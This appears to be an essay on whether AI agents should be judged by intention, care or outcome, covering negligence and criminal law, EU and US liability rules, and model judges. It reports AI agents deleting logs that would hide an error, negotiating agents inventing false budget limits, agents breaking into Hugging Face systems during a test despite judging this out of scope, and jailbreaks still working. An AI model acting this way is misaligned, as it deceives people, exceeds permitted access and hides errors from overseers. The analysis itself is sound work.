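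A more serious objection, which Ward and colleagues acknowledge, is that the behavioural version of their definition could attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. On the simplest wording even a thermostat might qualify, since it leaves the heating off when something else keeps the room warm. They answer that attributing intentions is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent, adapting to many different changes to reach the same result. They think GPT-4 came close enough, but admit it is unclear how far a language model can be said to have a policy at all. If a model deletes logs to free up space when the task is worded one way, but for no apparent reason when it is worded another way, it doesn't have a stable intention to discover.

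The functional definition is enough for predicting what an agent will do, provided that investigators test it in the situations they care about and don't assume that the result applies everywhere. Shanahan's warning matters more when people blame the model. A successful test shows which changes would alter an agent's behaviour, but it can't show that the agent understood how its actions affected anyone, or that it deserves criticism in the way a person would.

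## Whether AI agents should be judged by intention, care or outcome

People judge an AI agent's actions for different purposes, and a fact that settles the matter for one purpose can be useless for another. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's only backup because someone mislabeled the folder. The company's safety team wants to know what the agent will do next, and its engineers want to know what to fix. The customer wants compensation and may also want somebody to blame.

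| Purpose of judging | Most useful evidence | Does luck after the act matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | What the agent was trying to do, and how often it does it | No, except for estimating how bad the harm could be |
| Correcting the system | Why the failure happened | Only for deciding what to fix first |
| Compensating victims | What the victim lost and who caused it | Yes |
| Blaming someone who deserves it | What a person or company meant, knew and could have prevented | Disputed |

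If the deletion was deliberate, engineers may need to retrain the agent or tighten its permissions, but if a wrong label caused it, they need to correct the label and may not need to change the agent. They can't determine the cause from the size of the customer's loss.

Courts already define intention differently for different purposes. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, describe legal intention as a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of someone's mental state. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man said he was joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm. The court enforced the contract because the buyer could reasonably take his words and conduct as serious. A criminal court, by contrast, has to decide whether the evidence shows a guilty mind, because it is deciding whether to punish.

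### Predicting what an agent will do

Imagine that 10% of models have a harmful disposition, meaning that they will knowingly do damage to finish a task. In a standard test, 30% of runs with these models contain a harmful attempt that the server blocks. The other models produce a blocked attempt in 1% of runs. If an evaluator tests 1,000 models once each, the results will look like this on average:

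| | Harmful disposition (100 models) | No harmful disposition (900 models) | Chance that a model with this result is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt | 30 | 9 | 30 / 39 = 77% |
| Accident, equally likely in both groups (5%) | 5 | 45 | 5 / 50 = 10% |

One blocked attempt raises the probability of a harmful disposition from 10% to about 77%, although nobody was hurt. The accident leaves it at 10%, however much damage it did.

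The 77% depends heavily on the evaluator's ability to recognise an attempt. If she mistook clumsiness for an attempt often enough to raise the 1% to 5%, the probability would fall to 40%. A run without a blocked attempt lowers the probability only from 10% to about 7%.

An accident can still be evidence of carelessness. If a fifth of models are careless, and careless models have accidents in 10% of runs while the others have them in 2%, one accident raises the probability that a model is careless from 20% to 56%.

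Knowing how luck turned out after the act doesn't improve these predictions. Suppose that half of all servers keep a spare copy and that the agent can't tell which ones do. Counting only the deletions that destroyed data then halves the number of cases from both kinds of model, so the proportions stay the same. The proportions would change if harmful models deliberately picked folders without copies, but then the loss wouldn't be due to luck.

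Outcomes also matter when the safety team estimates how severe the harm could be. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in 1 of 1,000 runs, a tenth of those folders have no copy, and each loss costs $50,000, the expected cost is $5 per run. The share of folders without a copy and the cost of each loss come from records of what happened after past deletions. Compensation depends on the outcome in the individual case, since a customer with a spare copy has lost little or nothing even if the agent intended serious harm.

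### Judging by outcome

Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole should face strict liability offences, which require neither intention nor carelessness. Krook compares them to chemical companies that pollute waterways. Some European politicians want something similar in civil law. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament who compares harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay.

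The best argument for this position is that a victim can usually show what she lost but can't rerun the agent dozens of times to find out what it was trying to do.

Luck also matters less to a company than to a single agent. If skipping a check destroys data in 1 of 1,000 runs, a company with a million runs will cause about 1,000 losses. It is reasonable to charge the company for these losses, because the total will closely match the risk it created. But an evaluator who watches only 500 runs has a 61% chance of seeing no loss (0.999⁵⁰⁰), so outcomes are a poor basis for scoring a short test.

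One objection to strict liability is that it applies only after someone has been harmed. Another is that it can penalise a company that took every known precaution. Krook acknowledges that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, still work after more than twenty years of research into such attacks. A company can't build a defence that nobody has worked out, although liability might lead it to delay a release. Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay.

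### Judging by care

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes holding AI systems to the standard of reasonable care that negligence law applies to people. In an English case from 1837, a man ignored repeated warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard, and it burned down his neighbour's property. The court made him pay even though he said he hadn't been intelligent enough to foresee this. Rane concludes that a model's reputation for erratic behaviour doesn't excuse the harm it does.

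The standard doesn't require anyone to foresee the exact accident. In a 1949 case, a company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because an explosion was a foreseeable kind of accident. Similarly, AI developers can often foresee that an agent may exceed its instructions, even if they don't know how it will do so.

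*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) also defends objective standards. Many laws apply only to people who meant or knew what they were doing, so a company might escape them by using software that has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law is lenient towards honest mistakes, especially in speech, largely to protect human liberty, because people who feared punishment for every error would say less. They argue that AI programs have no liberty to protect, so companies that use them should have to meet a standard of reasonable care.

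Rane mainly asks whether the AI system behaved reasonably, while Ayres and Balkin ask whether the people who designed and used it did. The answers can differ, because an agent may do something absurd in one run despite careful testing, or behave perfectly without having been tested. Safety evaluators need to know about the agent's conduct, but a court deciding who should pay needs to know how the company behaved.

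It is also unclear what counts as reasonable for a machine. An agent can check a thousand folders in the time a person takes to check one, so a human standard may be too low. Rane treats the human standard as a minimum, and distinguishes the reasonable person from the average person, who may sometimes text while driving. But in Arbel's experiments on negligence, both people and models relied more on how common a precaution was than on what it cost. If judges apply the standard that way, an industry can make it reasonable to skip a check by never doing that check. Krook describes a partial safeguard in English law, where professionals can use accepted practice as a defence only if that practice stands up to logical scrutiny.

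### Judging by functional intention

Gervais and Nay would treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional where this serves a specific legal purpose, without claiming that the agent has a mind. In their experiment, AI agents negotiated with each other 100 times and always reached agreement, often by inventing budget limits and costs that weren't in their instructions. A company is generally responsible for the lies a human negotiator tells while acting within the authority the company granted. Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to AI agents, so an agent's apparent purpose helps to show that the company is responsible.

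Outside the law, the main reason to judge an agent by its intention is that intention helps predict behaviour, but intention is hard to establish. Anthropic had to withdraw its first account of why its models attacked real systems, even though it could read the models' reasoning and rerun them.

Ayres and Balkin would simply presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. The agent that deleted log files to free up disk space would then count as also intending to hide its error, because it knew the deletion would hide it. This presumption is useful in court because it stops a company from escaping liability by saying that its agent didn't intend the result. But it would mislead an engineer, because an agent that aims to free up disk space needs a different fix from one that aims to hide its error.

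A different objection is that asking what the agent intended distracts from the people in charge. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators who start with the agents' behaviour risk making OpenAI's defence for it. The paper would have them start with management's decisions, including those made during the roughly nine weeks between the first sign of trouble and the end of the experiment.

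This is a good argument about who should pay or be punished. It is a less convincing reason to ignore the agents' aims, because those aims help predict what the agents would do in the next test. If managers could see what the agents were trying to do and let them continue, evidence of those aims also counts against the managers.

### Crimes that nobody intended

Criminal law has the most trouble with AI agents, because it usually requires both a criminal act and a guilty mind. In one of Krook's examples, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to run the parts that need a human. The user never meant to commit a crime, the developer didn't foresee it, and the agent isn't a legal person.

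The people it hired may be innocent as well. In an old English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murder but didn't convict her, because she didn't know about the poison, just as Grace doesn't when she thinks it is sugar. In the pyramid scheme, nobody corresponds to the husband, who did know.

Krook works through five such situations under UK law. The AI agent itself is never liable.

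| Situation | User | Developer | Person the agent hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent turns an innocent request into a crime | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| User orders a crime | Liable | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on intention | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
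| Many agents instruct each other | Depends on intention | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Counting the AI agent as a fourth party gives 20 outcomes. Krook finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine. Including the agent makes the liability gap look larger than it is, because the agent accounts for five of the nine and nobody can prosecute it. The gap is clearest in the first situation, where Krook's finding also differs from public opinion. Carro and Lagnado's participants still put some blame on a user who had asked only for money and whose agent chose to hack banks.

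Gervais and Nay think existing law can apply to more developers than this table suggests. Recklessness doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular crime, so a developer may be reckless if it releases an agent without safeguards after its tests show that the agent breaks rules to reach its goals. Avoiding such tests to stay ignorant could count as knowledge. Gervais and Nay also suggest offences for deploying dangerously uncontrolled agents. Unlike strict liability, these would cover a company whose agent happened to cause no harm, but they warn that broad versions could discourage innovation.

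If a developer tested an AI agent carefully and found no problems, there may be nobody to convict when the agent causes harm. Under criminal law, nobody is guilty either when a person kills a friend through an honest and reasonable mistake.

Prosecuting the agent wouldn't help much. Krook points out that if the authorities punish one copy of a model, the user can open a new chat, while punishing the whole model also penalises the copies that did nothing wrong. Making AI agents legal persons doesn't solve this either. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that earlier nonhuman legal persons, such as companies and rivers, always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human behind it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing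 agents to obey human laws, which would correct the system instead of punishing it.

### Liability rules in the EU and the United States

European law is moving towards liability without fault. A directive that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), sellers can be liable for faulty updates and for missing security updates as long as they control the software. Austria's government had not yet put the necessary bill before parliament in early December. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive applies to companies that sell an AI agent under their own brand, but that it doesn't cover money the agent loses.

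Even this isn't judgment by outcome alone, because the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes the rules as compensation for damage from defective products. An agent that behaved sensibly but relied on a label the customer got wrong might not be defective.

A second directive, specifically on AI liability, would have let courts presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over reviving it, with Socialists and Greens in favour and the centre-right saying the EU's AI Act is enough. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that the debate now includes harm during testing, before a company has sold anything. The Hugging Face break-in was such a case.

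American rules come from court decisions and state laws. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Gervais and Nay report that the court considered the product's design and foreseeable risks, and didn't need to decide whether the chatbot was conscious. The ruling didn't establish that the company was at fault.

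Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relies on this law in a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. It sued in September under the state's unfair competition law, alleging that OpenAI violated a California hacking law that forbids "knowingly" accessing computer systems without permission. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI's staff either knew about the access or deliberately avoided knowing.

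The January law removes an excuse, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew. In its complaint, the nonprofit also alleges that some agents' reasoning described their actions as "out of scope and unethical", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That is evidence of what the agents recognised, but a court may not treat it as evidence of what the company knew. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The nonprofit wants a court order to prevent further break-ins, not damages.

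### Should model judges copy people?

People often judge the same act more harshly when it ends badly. Developers could train model judges to do the same, or to ignore the outcome.

The best argument for having models copy the outcome effect in people's judgments is that it isn't always a mistake. If the record doesn't show how risky a deletion was, the loss of the data is some evidence that spare copies were rare and the deletion was therefore risky. Many of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants also seemed, on reflection, to accept harsher punishment for the unlucky agent, and it isn't obvious that an AI company should overrule them. A model that predicts how jurors or the public will react needs to copy the effect even if it is a mistake.

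The best argument for correcting this effect is that people often reject it themselves when they can see both endings as they assign blame. American courts also try to exclude hindsight when they review police violence. Under the Supreme Court decision that Rane quotes, they must take the view of "a reasonable officer on the scene". Jurors find this difficult because they already know the ending. An evaluator can keep the ending from a model judge by cutting the record just after the agent's last action and giving it to a fresh copy of the model.

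Correction is better for scoring an agent's conduct, especially if the scores will train the agent. A judge that excuses a missing check when the agent gets lucky would reward carelessness in almost every run where it does no damage. A second copy of the judge could read the full record and report the harm separately, for anyone deciding on compensation or estimating severity.

Hiding the ending removes some evidence about risk. The evaluator can replace it with better evidence by telling the first judge how often similar folders had spare copies across many earlier runs. If the agent could have looked up that figure before it acted, the judge can fairly expect the agent to have considered it.
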